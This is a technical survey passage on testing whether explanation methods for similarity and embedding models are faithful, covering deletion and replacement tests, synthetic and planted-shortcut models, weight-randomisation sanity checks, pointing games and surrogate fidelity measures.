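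Song and colleagues trace this to the shape of the removed area. With blurred maps, the removed pixels form solid blocks, and removing a block damages an image more than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, a retrained network still reached 71 percent accuracy when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28 percent when a random rectangle of the same area was removed.

In ordinary deletion tests, too, a random control should match the explanation in both shape and size. If a heat map highlights one solid region of a face, the tester should compare it with random solid regions, because scattered pixels would be too easy to outperform.

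ROAR is a poor fit for similarity scores because it needs correct labels, requires training a new encoder for every explanation method and removal level, and measures results over a whole dataset rather than for any particular score.

### Keeping equal amounts of the input

Some tests remove words softly. They scale each word's attribution to between 0 and 1 and use it as the probability of keeping that word's vector, which is otherwise set to zero. The number of words kept therefore depends on how high a method's scaled attributions tend to be.

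*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) measured how many words attribution methods kept from film reviews, using a Llama language model. One method kept 8 words on average, while random scores kept 80. On the uncorrected sufficiency measure, the random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 words.

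Their correction raises each of the m scores sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target share π:

(1/m) × Σ over i of sᵢ^α = π

For example, if one method gives three words scores of 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, it keeps 0.84 words on average. Another gives them 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 and keeps 1.4. The second method's scores are the square roots of the first's, so the two methods differ only in scale and should get the same result.

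With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both language models tested. But the explanation methods did better than random scores only when more than about half of the words were kept, so their ranking of the top few words may still have been poor.

A deletion test needs this correction only when the number of parts removed varies between methods, for instance when a tester removes every part with a positive contribution. Even then, removing equal numbers of words doesn't guarantee removing equal amounts of information, since "the" counts as much as "flights". Huang and Chan also acknowledge that the altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

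### Comparing with chance under two operators

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, ran the same test with two operators, meaning two ways of taking words out. They tested explanations based on attention weights and on gradients, for seven language models and four English classification tasks. The test keeps the 20 percent of tokens that an explanation ranks highest. It either deletes the rest or replaces them with tokens from other examples, excluding words that would give away the label. The result is the share of the original score that survives, measured from the score of an empty text:

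retention = [ s(altered text) − s(empty text) ] / [ s(full text) − s(empty text) ]

In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. The explanation picks "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the score to 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. Replacing them instead produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61, so retention is 0.39.

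They then repeat the calculation for M random sets of the same number of tokens, usually 50. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. The p-value estimates how often a random choice would do at least as well:

p = (1 + number of random sets with at least the same retention) / (M + 1)

In the illustration, the explanation beats 46 of 50 random sets under deletion, a win rate of 92 percent. If the other four sets did at least as well as the explanation, p is 5/51, or about 0.10, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. With 50 sets, p cannot fall below 1/51, or about 0.02. Testing hundreds of texts requires a correction for chance successes, which Basu and Chakraborty apply. Such corrections lower the p-value needed for significance, so a tester who wants a verdict on each text should use more random sets.

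Averaged over many texts, an uninformative explanation should win about 50 percent of the time. Here are some of the win rates:

| Model and explanation | Task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, attention | e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, gradients | e-SNLI | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, attention | IMDB (long film reviews) | 71.3% | 91.8% |
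| Qwen 2.5, attention | e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention looks slightly better than gradients under deletion but far worse under replacement, where it does worse than chance. On film reviews, the gap between deletion and replacement is reversed, probably because deleting 80 percent of a long review badly damages the text. Gaps this large were unusual. Of the 28 combinations of model and task tested for attention, switching between deletion and replacement moved five across the 55 percent threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

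When the operators disagree, it isn't clear which result to trust. Replacement keeps the text at its natural length, but it can produce unnatural English such as "gorgeous a seductive an", and the new words can themselves affect the similarity score. Comparing the explanation with random sets of words helps because those texts are damaged too, but this cancels the damage only if it is about equal in both. The damage can be unequal because an explanation that keeps a whole phrase leaves more readable text than a random set of scattered words does.

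All of these are classification tasks in which a language model reads the entire input at once, so the win rates are weak evidence about embedding models. The procedure can still be used for them if s becomes the similarity to a fixed partner and the empty text's similarity to that partner replaces s(empty text). If the real pair scores lower than the empty text does, the denominator is negative and reverses every comparison, so the tester should compare the raw scores instead.

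In a similarity test, the tester must also check replacement words for accidental matches with the partner text, rather than for clues to the label as in a classification test. For example, filling a gap in the flights query with "hotel" would bring it closer to any page about hotels. Averaging over several random fillings reduces this risk. When testing links, the tester should draw the fillings for the two texts independently, so that they don't systematically match each other.

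For some encoders, masking is a doubtful substitute for deletion. On a sentiment task with GPT-2, Basu and Chakraborty found that attention had a win rate of 59.8 percent under deletion but about 13 percent with mask or padding symbols, because masking produces degenerate outputs in such models. Many recent text encoders are derived from similar language models, so a tester should check how these symbols affect an encoder before using them.

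### Swapping one object in a caption

A tester can avoid leaving holes in an input by changing it into another natural input. Moeller and colleagues did this for CLIP by replacing one object in a caption with a different but plausible object, so that the caption no longer matched the photograph. They made 100 such pairs by hand from COCO and generated others automatically from Hard Negative Captions (HNC). For each pair, they recorded the change in the similarity score and the change in the attribution between the object's name and the region that contains the object.

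| | COCO | HNC |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score fell | 95.2% | 89.1% |
| Attribution to the object's region fell | 95.2% | 74.1% |

This is the most direct evidence so far that the falls in CLIP's score and in these attributions aren't just reactions to broken inputs. But the two rows are separate counts, so on HNC the score and the attribution could have fallen together in as few as 63.2 percent of the pairs or as many as 74.1 percent. Like the pointing game, this test also relies on regions marked by human annotators, but CLIP may recognise a surfboard mainly by the waves around it.

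Even perfect agreement about the direction of the change would be limited evidence. The score fell in 95.2 percent of the COCO pairs, so a method that always reported a fall would be right that often without using the model. Agreement in size is harder to achieve by accident. If one swap lowers the score by 0.10 and the attribution by 0.01, and another lowers the score by 0.01 and the attribution by 0.10, the directions agree both times, but the explanation ranks the importance of the two objects in the wrong order.

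To test whether the changes match in size, we could plot the change in the attribution against the change in the score over many swaps and report both the correlation and the typical difference. The comparison has to use the entries for the swapped word, because if each table adds up to its own score, the change in the total matches the change in the score by construction. The entries for that word don't have to match the change in the score exactly, since swapping it also changes how the encoder represents its neighbours. It would also help to include swaps that should change little, such as "sofa" for "couch", because a method that always reports a fall would fail on those whenever the score stays the same.

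### Choosing an operator

Swapping a word measures its effect relative to the replacement. In the original flights example, deleting "Paris" raises the dot product by 0.5, while replacing it with "Rome" raises it by 0.75. Both numbers are correct, and which one is relevant depends on what the explanation is meant to measure. If it measures contributions relative to a reference input, the test should include that reference as a replacement. For example, Moeller and colleagues' integrated Jacobians use a black image as the reference, while their version of InteractionLIME is fitted to images with the average colour in the missing patches. A deletion test that uses only one of these replacements may favour the method that uses the same one.

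Where possible, the altered input should be something the encoder could plausibly receive. Deleting "Paris" from "cheap flights Paris" is fine because it leaves an ordinary search query. With a long document, it is better to remove a few sentences, or replace them with sentences from other documents, than to delete most of the text. To test the effect of glasses in a photograph of a face, a second photograph of the same person without glasses, if one is available, is better than a grey bar across the eyes.

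One operator is enough when it matches the user's question, such as what would happen if they dropped a word from their query. For a general claim that a method is faithful, Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two operators and treating any gap between them as uncertainty about the result. The two should fail in different ways. Black patches and grey patches both leave hard-edged blocks, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between grey patches and a natural edit. If a method beats matched random controls under one operator and loses to them under the other, the tester should report both results, because an average would hide the disagreement.

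## Testing on models whose reasons are known or destroyed

When two ways of removing words give opposite results, it is hard to know which to believe, because nobody knows the correct explanation of a real encoder's score. Researchers can instead build or train a similarity model whose scores have a known basis and check whether the explanation identifies it. They can also replace a trained model's weights with random ones and check whether the explanation changes, as it should if it describes what the model learned.

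*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes two versions of the first approach. In a white box check, the tester takes a transparent model, such as the toy encoder in the flights example, and explains it as if its workings were hidden. In a controlled synthetic data check, the tester trains an ordinary network on artificial data designed so that the correct reasons are known.

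### Counting matching digits

Eberle and colleagues used artificial data to test BiLRP, which traces each coordinate of the embeddings back to the inputs. They wrote a program that counts the matches between two random sequences of six digits, so the matching pairs are the correct explanation of the count. They then trained a neural network to reproduce the count as a dot product.

The network receives each digit as a vector of ten non-negative numbers. Eberle and colleagues made the vectors for different digits resemble one another so that the task wouldn't be too simple. The network takes in each sequence as 60 numbers, passes it through two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and outputs an embedding with 50 coordinates. After 10,000 training steps, the mean squared error was 0.001, so the network's count was typically off by about 0.03.

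They compared BiLRP with three simpler methods. Here H_ii′ is the second derivative of the score with respect to number i of the first input and number i′ of the second:

- Saliency: (x_i x′_i′)²
- Curvature: (H_ii′)²
- Hessian × Product: x_i x′_i′ H_ii′

Every method produces a 60 by 60 table of numbers, which was condensed to 6 by 6, with one number for each pair of digits. Agreement with the correct table was measured by flattening both tables into vectors and averaging the cosine between them over many examples.

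Saliency couldn't tell matching digits from others, which is unsurprising since its formula doesn't involve the network. Curvature did no better. Hessian × Product came much closer to the correct table but wrongly gave some pairs negative contributions. BiLRP with γ = 0.09, the best value, reduced these considerably and agreed best with the table. Hessian × Product is BiLRP with γ = 0, so the improvement comes entirely from γ. Choosing γ on the same task used to compare the methods favours BiLRP somewhat, because the other methods have nothing to tune.

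The cosine between tables can also overstate how well they agree. In the flights example, the table made by multiplying row and column totals gets most of the links wrong, yet its cosine with the correct table is 0.91, because both assign most of the credit to "flights" and "airfare". The flat table's cosine is 0.36. A tester should report such reference values alongside the result.

### Whether equal scores mean equal reasons

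Eberle and colleagues argue that the program and the trained network should have the same explanations because they are functional copies of each other. This is close to an assumption listed by Jacovi and Goldberg, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which isn't true in general. Suppose every input contains two copies of a number, and one encoder uses the first copy while another uses the second. Their scores agree on every valid input, but a faithful explanation must attribute the score to a different copy for each encoder.

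The digit task mostly avoids this problem. Random digits carry no information about one another, so a network that counts correctly for every sequence has to use every digit. It can still spread its reliance over a digit's ten numbers in many ways, but condensing the table to one number per pair of digits hides most of these differences.

Even so, the correct table depends on the choice of baseline. Giving each match 1 and every other pair 0 measures contributions relative to a blank. Two random digits match one time in ten, so relative to random digits a match contributes 0.9 and a mismatch −0.1, and small negative entries for mismatches would be correct. The random-digit baseline can't justify Hessian × Product's entries, because they are supposed to add up to the count itself.

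### Counting shared nouns with a transformer

Vasileiou and Eberle applied the idea to real sentences and a much larger network. They trained a BERT encoder to predict how many nouns and proper nouns two sentences share, using sentence pairs from a standard similarity dataset. The correct table links each shared noun to its counterpart and has zeros everywhere else.

The rank correlation between the predicted and true counts was 0.94 on the training pairs and 0.89 on the test pairs. The average cosines between the explanations and the correct tables were:

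| Explanation | Agreement with the true noun pairs |
|---|---|
| BiLRP | 0.81 |
| Matching token vectors | 0.67 |
| Hessian × Product | 0.62 |

Token matching linked identical words of every kind. A simple case gives about the same result. If two sentences share two nouns and two other words, and an explanation gives all four matches equal weight, its cosine with the correct table is 2 / (√2 × √4), or 0.71. Hessian × Product picked out nouns better, but it gave many pairs negative values, and its links became hard to read when the sentences shared many words.

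BiLRP's 0.81 is clearly better, but it still allows sizeable errors. In the same example, an explanation could score 0.81 while giving the two irrelevant matches 72 percent as much weight as the nouns.

It is also unclear how much of the remaining disagreement comes from BiLRP rather than from the model's errors. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the predictions, so it can be high even when the predicted counts are wrong. The mean squared error was 0.21 in training but 0.87 on the test pairs, where it corresponds to a typical error of about 0.9 nouns. If the model predicts three shared nouns for a pair that has two, a faithful table has to account for the extra one, which lowers its score in the comparison.

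The model could also get the right count partly from cues other than the shared nouns, because words in natural sentences, unlike random digits, predict one another. Long sentences tend to share more nouns than short ones, so the model might rely partly on length. It might also detect a noun partly from the "the" in front of it, and a faithful explanation would then give "the" some credit. But an explanation method that simply picked out shared nouns would get a perfect score whatever the model did.

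A tester can check how the model reaches its prediction before looking at any explanation. Replacing a shared noun in one sentence with an unrelated noun should lower the predicted count by one, while replacing a shared verb should leave the count unchanged. If the model passes on most pairs, the noun table is a reasonable standard for those pairs. The tester can leave out the others, or at least report them separately.

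### Restricting the route by hand

Another option is to fix part of the network so that fewer routes exist. Eberle and colleagues built such a network to compare scanned tables of numbers in astronomy textbooks from the 15th to the 17th centuries. Its first layers learn to detect single digits. Its later layers, written by hand, detect each of the 100 pairs of neighbouring digits, from 00 to 99, and add up how strongly each pair appears on the page. The similarity score is the dot product of the two pages' totals.

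If the detectors work perfectly and "37" appears twice in one table and three times in the other, it contributes 2 × 3 = 6 to the score. Each of the six pairs with one "37" from each table should therefore get 1. The fixed layers don't determine how to divide that 1 between the 3 and the 7, because the detector needs both.

Eberle and colleagues were using BiLRP to check this network, not testing BiLRP. The explanation linked matching digits, including ones at different places on the page. For a general image network, it also attributed similarity to table borders. This is encouraging for BiLRP, but it comes from a single pair of tables. The first network's learned digit detectors could also make mistakes, so a link to a border wouldn't necessarily be an error in the explanation.

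### From small models to large ones

The digit network has no attention or layer normalisation, two of the components that stop BiLRP's contributions from adding up to the similarity score in transformers, so a good result on it can't show that the repairs for those components work.

The settings didn't carry over either. The best γ for the digit network was about 0.09. For the image classifier VGG-16, Eberle and colleagues lowered γ in steps from 0.5 in the early layers to 0 in the last ones. The version for transformers uses special rules for the troublesome components and γ = 0 elsewhere. Someone who tuned BiLRP on the digits and applied it unchanged to a sentence encoder would be using a setting that its developers chose for neither of their larger models.

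Failure on a small model is more informative than success. If a method can't find matching digits in a network this simple, we have little reason to trust it on a search engine's encoder. If the failure comes from something peculiar to the small network, the method's defenders should be able to identify it.

### Planting a shortcut in a real encoder

A planted shortcut is a middle course between a toy model and a model whose reasons are unknown. The tester takes a real encoder and trains it to rely on an artificial cue, so that at least one reason for its scores is known. For a text encoder, the test could go like this:

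1. Invent a marker, such as the made-up word "zorvex".
2. Insert it into both texts of some unrelated pairs and label those pairs as similar.
3. Train a copy of the encoder on these pairs together with ordinary ones.
4. Check on new pairs that the marker raises the score when both texts contain it.
5. See whether the explanation links the two markers.

The fourth step is essential because the encoder may have learned a different shortcut or none. Suppose two new texts have a dot product of 0.10 without the marker, 0.12 with it in either text, and 0.70 with it in both. The joint effect is 0.70 − 0.12 − 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.56. If the encoder had instead learned that "zorvex" in a single text makes that text similar to everything, the scores with the marker in only one text would also have been high, and an explanation showing a strong link between the markers would have been wrong.

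A more demanding test would train several copies of the model, each with the marker in a different share of the training pairs. Across the copies, the link that the explanation assigns to the marker should grow with the marker's measured joint effect. The tester should also run the explanation method on the original encoder with the same marked texts. If the method highlights "zorvex" even though the word hardly affects that encoder's score, it is reacting to an unusual word rather than to the model.

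For images, the tester could add the same printed label to both photographs. This would imitate the PubMedCLIP case, in which BiLRP highlighted text-like annotations shared by two medical images, except that the tester would have planted the shortcut.

A planted marker is easy to find because it sits in one place and is unrelated to the rest of the input. An explanation that identifies it may still miss a shortcut spread over the whole text, such as a formal writing style. The test also covers only the part of the score that comes from the marker.

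### Randomising the weights

A tester can destroy a model's reasons instead of giving it a known one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this to image classifiers. They progressively replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the heat map at each stage with the original. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged.

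Maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues destroyed. They point out that these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without a trained model. A user judging by eye might well find the maps convincing, since a bird's outline is a plausible reason for calling it a bird.

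With integrated gradients, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the contributions were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. The method multiplies derivatives by the input, so the input's shape remains visible even when the derivatives are random. Pair matrices from integrated Jacobians contain such a factor for each input, so a test on them should keep the signs too.

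They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the training set, and compared the resulting maps with those for ordinary networks. The equivalent for an image-and-caption model would be to shuffle the captions among the images before training. An explanation that still linked "dog" to the dog in each photograph would need other evidence that it was faithful to the model.

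### Why noise passes and faithful explanations can fail

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* calls sensitivity to the weights a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. The multiplied table for the flights example, for instance, would pass a test of this sensitivity because it changes whenever the word vectors change, yet most of its links are wrong.

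Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more awkward problem, which is that the test rewards noise. One common way to compare two maps A and B is structural similarity, which multiplies two factors for each patch of the image:

SSIM = [ (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) ] × [ (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂) ]

Here μ is a map's mean in the patch, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. A low value means the map has changed, which counts in its favour. If both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01, the second factor is 0.50 for two maps with a covariance of 0.5 and 0.005 for two maps of unrelated noise. A method that produced random noise would therefore come close to a perfect result.

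Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation did worse than three gradient-based methods when they randomised the model's weights, but substantially better when they covered the highest-ranked regions with blurred patches and measured the model's output. Several variants of relevance propagation, which BiLRP builds on, also beat the gradient-based methods in the covering test.

They also explain why a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. The partly randomised network is g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If φ doesn't respond to some part of the input, no g can respond to it either, so a faithful explanation must assign that part zero relevance both before and after randomisation. When they randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, lake surfaces and grass stayed irrelevant. In ResNet-34, shortcut connections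 carry signals past each layer, and the class scores after randomising a layer remained strongly correlated with the original scores.

Explanations of similarity models can also survive randomization because identical words start out as identical vectors, at least when the same network encodes both texts. Suppose an untrained encoder adds up random word vectors with 768 coordinates and length one. The dot product of a word with itself is 1, while that of two different words is typically about 0.04 in size. A faithful explanation of "cheap flights Paris" against "cheap hotel Paris" would link "cheap" to "cheap" and "Paris" to "Paris", and it would probably do the same for a trained encoder. The test works better on pairs without shared words, such as "cheap flights" and "low-cost airfare", because an encoder has to learn that those are related.

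Testers can partly fix this. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, describes a 2024 version of the test that averages the results over slightly noisy copies of the input to make the explanations more stable. This should reduce how much the test favours noisy maps, but it doesn't help with parts that a faithful map should leave unchanged. For those, the tester can record the similarity score after each randomisation. If the scores for many pairs hardly change, a stable explanation isn't evidence against the method.

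### The test applied to the Distance Explainer

Meijer and Bos ran the test on the Distance Explainer, which builds its maps from the distances between randomly masked images and a reference. They used the bee and fly pair and the class scores of VGG-16, and shuffled the weights within each layer. These are the rank correlations between the original map and the new ones:

| Shuffling | First step | Range over all 16 steps |
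|---|---|---|
| From the output down | 0.09 | −0.27 to 0.28 |
| From the input up | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.30 |
| One layer at a time | 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.92 |

The low correlations in the first two rows show that the method isn't just an edge detector, but for this kind of method that was almost certain in advance. The Distance Explainer gets information about the image only through random masks and the model's outputs, so it can't trace outlines by itself. It also always combines the tenth of the masks with the largest distances and the tenth with the smallest, however little the distances differ. If the shuffled network barely responds to the image, the resulting map is noise, which easily passes this test.

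When Meijer and Bos shuffled one layer at a time, the correlation stayed between 0.32 and 0.92 for twelve of the sixteen layers. They found this puzzling and suggested that the weights in those layers may vary so little that shuffling them barely changes the output. That would fit Binder and colleagues' finding that networks can still work after losing a layer. A first check would be to measure the distance between the bee and the fly after each shuffle. If shuffling the layer with a correlation of 0.92 hardly changed that distance, the stable map could be correct.

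### Why object boxes are not the correct answer

Building or altering a model takes work, so some tests instead use an existing standard, such as the boxes that people have drawn around objects in COCO and other image collections. In the pointing game, a tester selects an object's name in the caption and checks whether the explanation highlights the area inside that object's box. Moeller and colleagues used two versions of the game to test their integrated Jacobians on CLIP models. They measured how often the patch with the highest attribution lay inside the box, and what share of the positive attribution fell inside it.

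On COCO, with the original OpenAI model, the median share inside the box was 72.3 percent for their method, 38.6 percent for Interaction-CAM, and below 30 percent for the other three. They conclude that their method captures interactions between captions and images better than the others.

They then used the same measure to compare models. They trained the CLIP models further on each collection's own images and captions, with the usual training objective and without the boxes. The explanation method stayed the same, but the median share inside the boxes rose:

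| Model | COCO, before | COCO, after | Flickr30k, before | Flickr30k, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 72.3% | 78.0% | 64.4% | 73.4% |
| LAION | 49.4% | 71.1% | 38.2% | 54.6% |

Moeller and colleagues interpret the increase as the models getting better at connecting words with the right regions, which is plausible. But if changing the model can raise the share from 49.4 to 71.1 percent, the share doesn't measure the explanation alone. Someone who saw only the 49.4 percent couldn't tell whether the map misrepresented the model or the model was relying on regions outside the boxes.

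The model often seems responsible for the failures. Before the extra training, an average of 92 percent of the LAION model's attribution fell inside the box for sheep, but only 7 percent did for snowboards. Moeller and colleagues sorted about 200 of the worst cases for each of three models, and around half involved scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms or baseball fields. Snowboards may be such a case if the model relies on the snowy slope around them. Box size also affects the share, because a map that spreads its attribution evenly over the picture puts 60 percent of it inside a box that fills 60 percent of the picture.

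Comparing methods on one model doesn't remove the problem, because a program that ignored CLIP and located the object named in the caption would still score close to 100 percent, before and after the extra training. Randomising CLIP's weights would expose such a program, because the program's map would stay the same.

Joint deletion can show whether the map or the box better reflects what the model uses to match the image to the word "snowboard". If the joint effect with that word is 0.01 for the board and 0.06 for the slope, the map is faithful to the model even though it points outside the box.

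## Testing a surrogate of the similarity score

Planted markers and digit-counting networks are useful because the tester knows what the model responds to. A surrogate is simple enough that its user can see what it responds to, but the user wants to know what drives the encoder it is meant to explain. The usual evidence that the two work alike is fidelity, which measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the encoder's.

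### Fitting a simple model around one pair

A local surrogate reproduces the encoder's scores for altered versions of one pair of inputs. InteractionLIME, which Joukovsky and others proposed for dual encoders, adapts a method called LIME that does this for classifiers. In the version that Moeller and colleagues wrote for CLIP, the program hides each image patch and each caption token with a probability of 0.3. CLIP scores 1,000 of these altered pairs, and the program fits a bilinear formula, in which every term multiplies something from the image by something from the caption:

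predicted score = c + Σ over i, j of W_ij z_i z′_j

Here z_i is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, z′_j is defined the same way for caption token j, and c is a constant. The table W is the explanation.

In the flights example, the formula is exact for every mask if zero vectors replace the hidden words. W is then the table of nine products, and c is 0. The formula can't be exact if padding tokens of (0, 1, 0) replace the hidden words. Every product is zero when either text is blank, so the formula predicts c. But the actual dot product is 9 when both texts are blank, 12 when only "flights" is restored, and 6 when only "cheap" is restored.

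FIxLIP, the method of Baniecki and colleagues, avoids this with its numbers for single tokens. With a constant of 9, a value of 3 for "flights" and −3 for "cheap", it gets all three scores right. It finds its numbers by weighted least squares, minimising the average squared error over random masks M:

mean over M of [ s(M) − predicted score(M) ]²

Each token stays visible with probability p, so p determines how much weight each mask gets in the average.

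A dual encoder can score many masked pairs with relatively few forward passes. Embedding 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions takes 2,000 forward passes, and combining them gives a million scores. Baniecki and colleagues used about two million scores to explain one pair. Because the combinations reuse the same masks, they give less information than the same number of independently masked pairs would. The bound that Baniecki and colleagues prove allows for a worst case in which the million scores estimate the fitting error no better than 500 independent masks would.

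The number of masks matters because these surrogates have many coefficients. With a caption of ten tokens and an image of 200 patches, InteractionLIME has to fit 2,000 entries in W to 1,000 scores. Infinitely many versions of W could usually match those scores perfectly, and the program's penalty on large weights determines which one the user sees. FIxLIP would need 25,425 pair values for an image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens, but it can reduce this to 2,556 by keeping only the pairs among the 72 tokens with the strongest individual effects. A small error on the masks used for fitting is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate is right.

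### Which inputs a local fit describes

*On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) argues that the meaning of an explanation depends on the choice of neighbourhood, the set of altered inputs used for fitting. For FIxLIP, the neighbourhood depends on p. Suppose a query contains both "flights" and "airfares", and its score is 4 if either word is visible and 0 if neither is. The best-fitting surrogate with one number per word and no pair terms gives each word 4(1 − p), because restoring one word raises the score only when the other is hidden. So for the same encoder and query, each word gets 1.2 when p is 0.7 and 2.8 when p is 0.3, and both are the best fits for their neighbourhoods.

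Adding a pair value of −4 makes this surrogate exact for any p. But FIxLIP models interactions only up to pairs, so the surrogate depends on p again when three words duplicate one another.

InteractionLIME also gives more weight to samples that stay close to the original. The weight is the average of two cosines, one between the original and altered images and one between the original and altered captions. A sample with cosines of 0.9 and 0.7 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with cosines of 0.7 and 0.5 still gets 0.6, so the hiding probability probably does more than the weights to define the neighbourhood.

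In both methods, the neighbourhood almost never includes the complete pair the user asked about. With 226 tokens and p = 0.7, a typical mask leaves about 158 tokens visible, and the chance of drawing the complete pair is about 1 in 10³⁵. A surrogate could predict the masked scores well and still mispredict the complete pair's score, so the tester should check that prediction separately.

### Measuring the fit on new masks

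To test a local surrogate, the tester draws new masks from the same distribution and compares the predictions with the encoder's scores. One measure is explained variance:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the encoder's scores)

A surrogate's R² is 1 if it predicts the similarity scores perfectly and 0 if it always predicts the average score. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure that is easier to explain to users, the share of altered inputs for which the outputs of the surrogate and the original model differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

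These measures can disagree with rank correlation. If the encoder gives four masked pairs scores of 0.30, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.18, and the surrogate's predictions are all 0.10 too high, the rank correlation is 1. But R² is −4, and with a tolerance of 0.05 the share of matching outputs is zero. Baniecki and colleagues used rank correlation to compare FIxLIP with heat maps because most heat maps aren't scaled to predict scores. A fitted surrogate is, so a tester can report R² as well.

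Testing with a different p from the one used for fitting also helps, because a surrogate can be accurate for lightly masked inputs and poor for heavily masked ones. In the deletion curves of Baniecki and colleagues, FIxLIP was more faithful when fitted with p = 0.7 while less than half of the input had been deleted, and when fitted with p = 0.3 after that.

*Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) applies FIxLIP to a medical image-and-caption model. The tokenizer splits "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us", so the ordinary method splits the explanation among these fragments. The paper's version uses the caption's grammar to combine tokens into phrases, then hides or shows each phrase as a unit. On 128 short captions, the median rank correlation was close to 0.9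 for the phrase-based versions.

For captions of more than 30 words, they report adjusted R², which lowers R² to account for the number of coefficients. The version with separate tokens had over 70 variables, and its adjusted R² was below zero for two captions. Grouping reduced the text and image to fewer than 15 units and gave much higher values. However, grouping also makes the test easier, because the surrogate never has to predict the score of a caption that contains "sad" without "dle". A fair comparison would test both versions on the same set of new masks, not used to fit either one.

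In the insertion and deletion test, separate tokens did slightly better than phrases on the long captions. Rymarski and colleagues suggest this is because separate tokens track the model's scattered attention to adverbs and background noise, which grouping deliberately removes. But if BiomedCLIP responds to such words, a faithful explanation has to include them, though the grouped version may still be better for a doctor to read.

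### Replacing the encoder across a whole collection

A global surrogate has to match the encoder's scores for every pair in a collection, which is harder for a simple model than matching fewer pairs. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes how a surrogate that covers fewer inputs can be simpler at the same fidelity, or more accurate at the same complexity.

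One way around this is to keep the surrogate complex but give its embedding a readable structure. *SBERT studies Meaning Representations* (Opitz and Frank, 2022) does this with S3BERT, a modified copy of the sentence encoder SBERT. Opitz and Frank divided its 384 embedding coordinates into 15 blocks of 16, each meant to represent one aspect of meaning, such as negation or quantity, and left the remaining 144 as an unnamed residual. They trained the blocks using graphs that represent who does what to whom in a sentence. A set of measures scores how similar two sentences' graphs are in each aspect, and the cosine between the sentences' blocks for that aspect, such as their negation blocks, should match the score.

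A second training objective, the consistency loss, keeps the overall score close to that of the original encoder:

consistency loss = [ cos_SBERT(x, y) − cos_S3BERT(x, y) ]²

The training program averages this over every combination of a first and a second sentence in a batch. In a batch of 64 pairs, only 64 of the 4,096 combinations are the intended pairs. The program therefore trains the model to match SBERT mostly on sentences that have little to do with each other, while a search user mostly sees scores for closely related ones.

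Opitz and Frank evaluated S3BERT against human similarity ratings. On the STS benchmark, a standard set of rated sentence pairs, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.831 for SBERT, 0.837 for S3BERT, and only 0.517 for S3BERT trained without the consistency loss. S3BERT therefore predicts the ratings about as well as SBERT, but its scores may still differ from SBERT's. Two sets of scores that correlate with the ratings at 0.831 and 0.837 could have a rank correlation with each other as low as 0.39. The consistency loss makes such a low value unlikely, but someone who wants to explain SBERT's scores should measure the agreement directly. As with the shifted encoders, this isn't necessary for someone who deploys S3BERT itself.

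The structure also explains less of the score than it seems to. The overall cosine is a weighted sum of the cosines of the blocks F_k, with the residual as one more block:

cos(x, y) = Σ over k of w_k cos(F_k, F′_k), where w_k = ‖F_k‖ ‖F′_k‖ / (‖e‖ ‖e′‖)

Here e and e′ are the complete embeddings. For "The man likes cheese" and "The man doesn't like cheese", the negation blocks have a similarity of −0.30, which Opitz and Frank interpret as lowering the rating. The size of this effect depends on the weight. If every coordinate contributed equally to the embeddings' length, the weight would be 16/384, and negation would lower the cosine by about 0.01. A display should therefore show each weighted term instead of the similarities alone.

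The largest obstacle is the residual, whose similarity had a rank correlation of 0.993 with S3BERT's overall score on the STS benchmark, compared with 0.883 for the concepts block and 0.619 for the negation block. This doesn't prove that the residual produces nearly all of the score, because the blocks' similarities tend to rise and fall together. But a surrogate made of the residual alone would score almost perfectly on a rank-correlation test without explaining anything. The blocks' labels also need testing, since the negation block had a correlation of only 0.33 with the graph measure it was trained to match.

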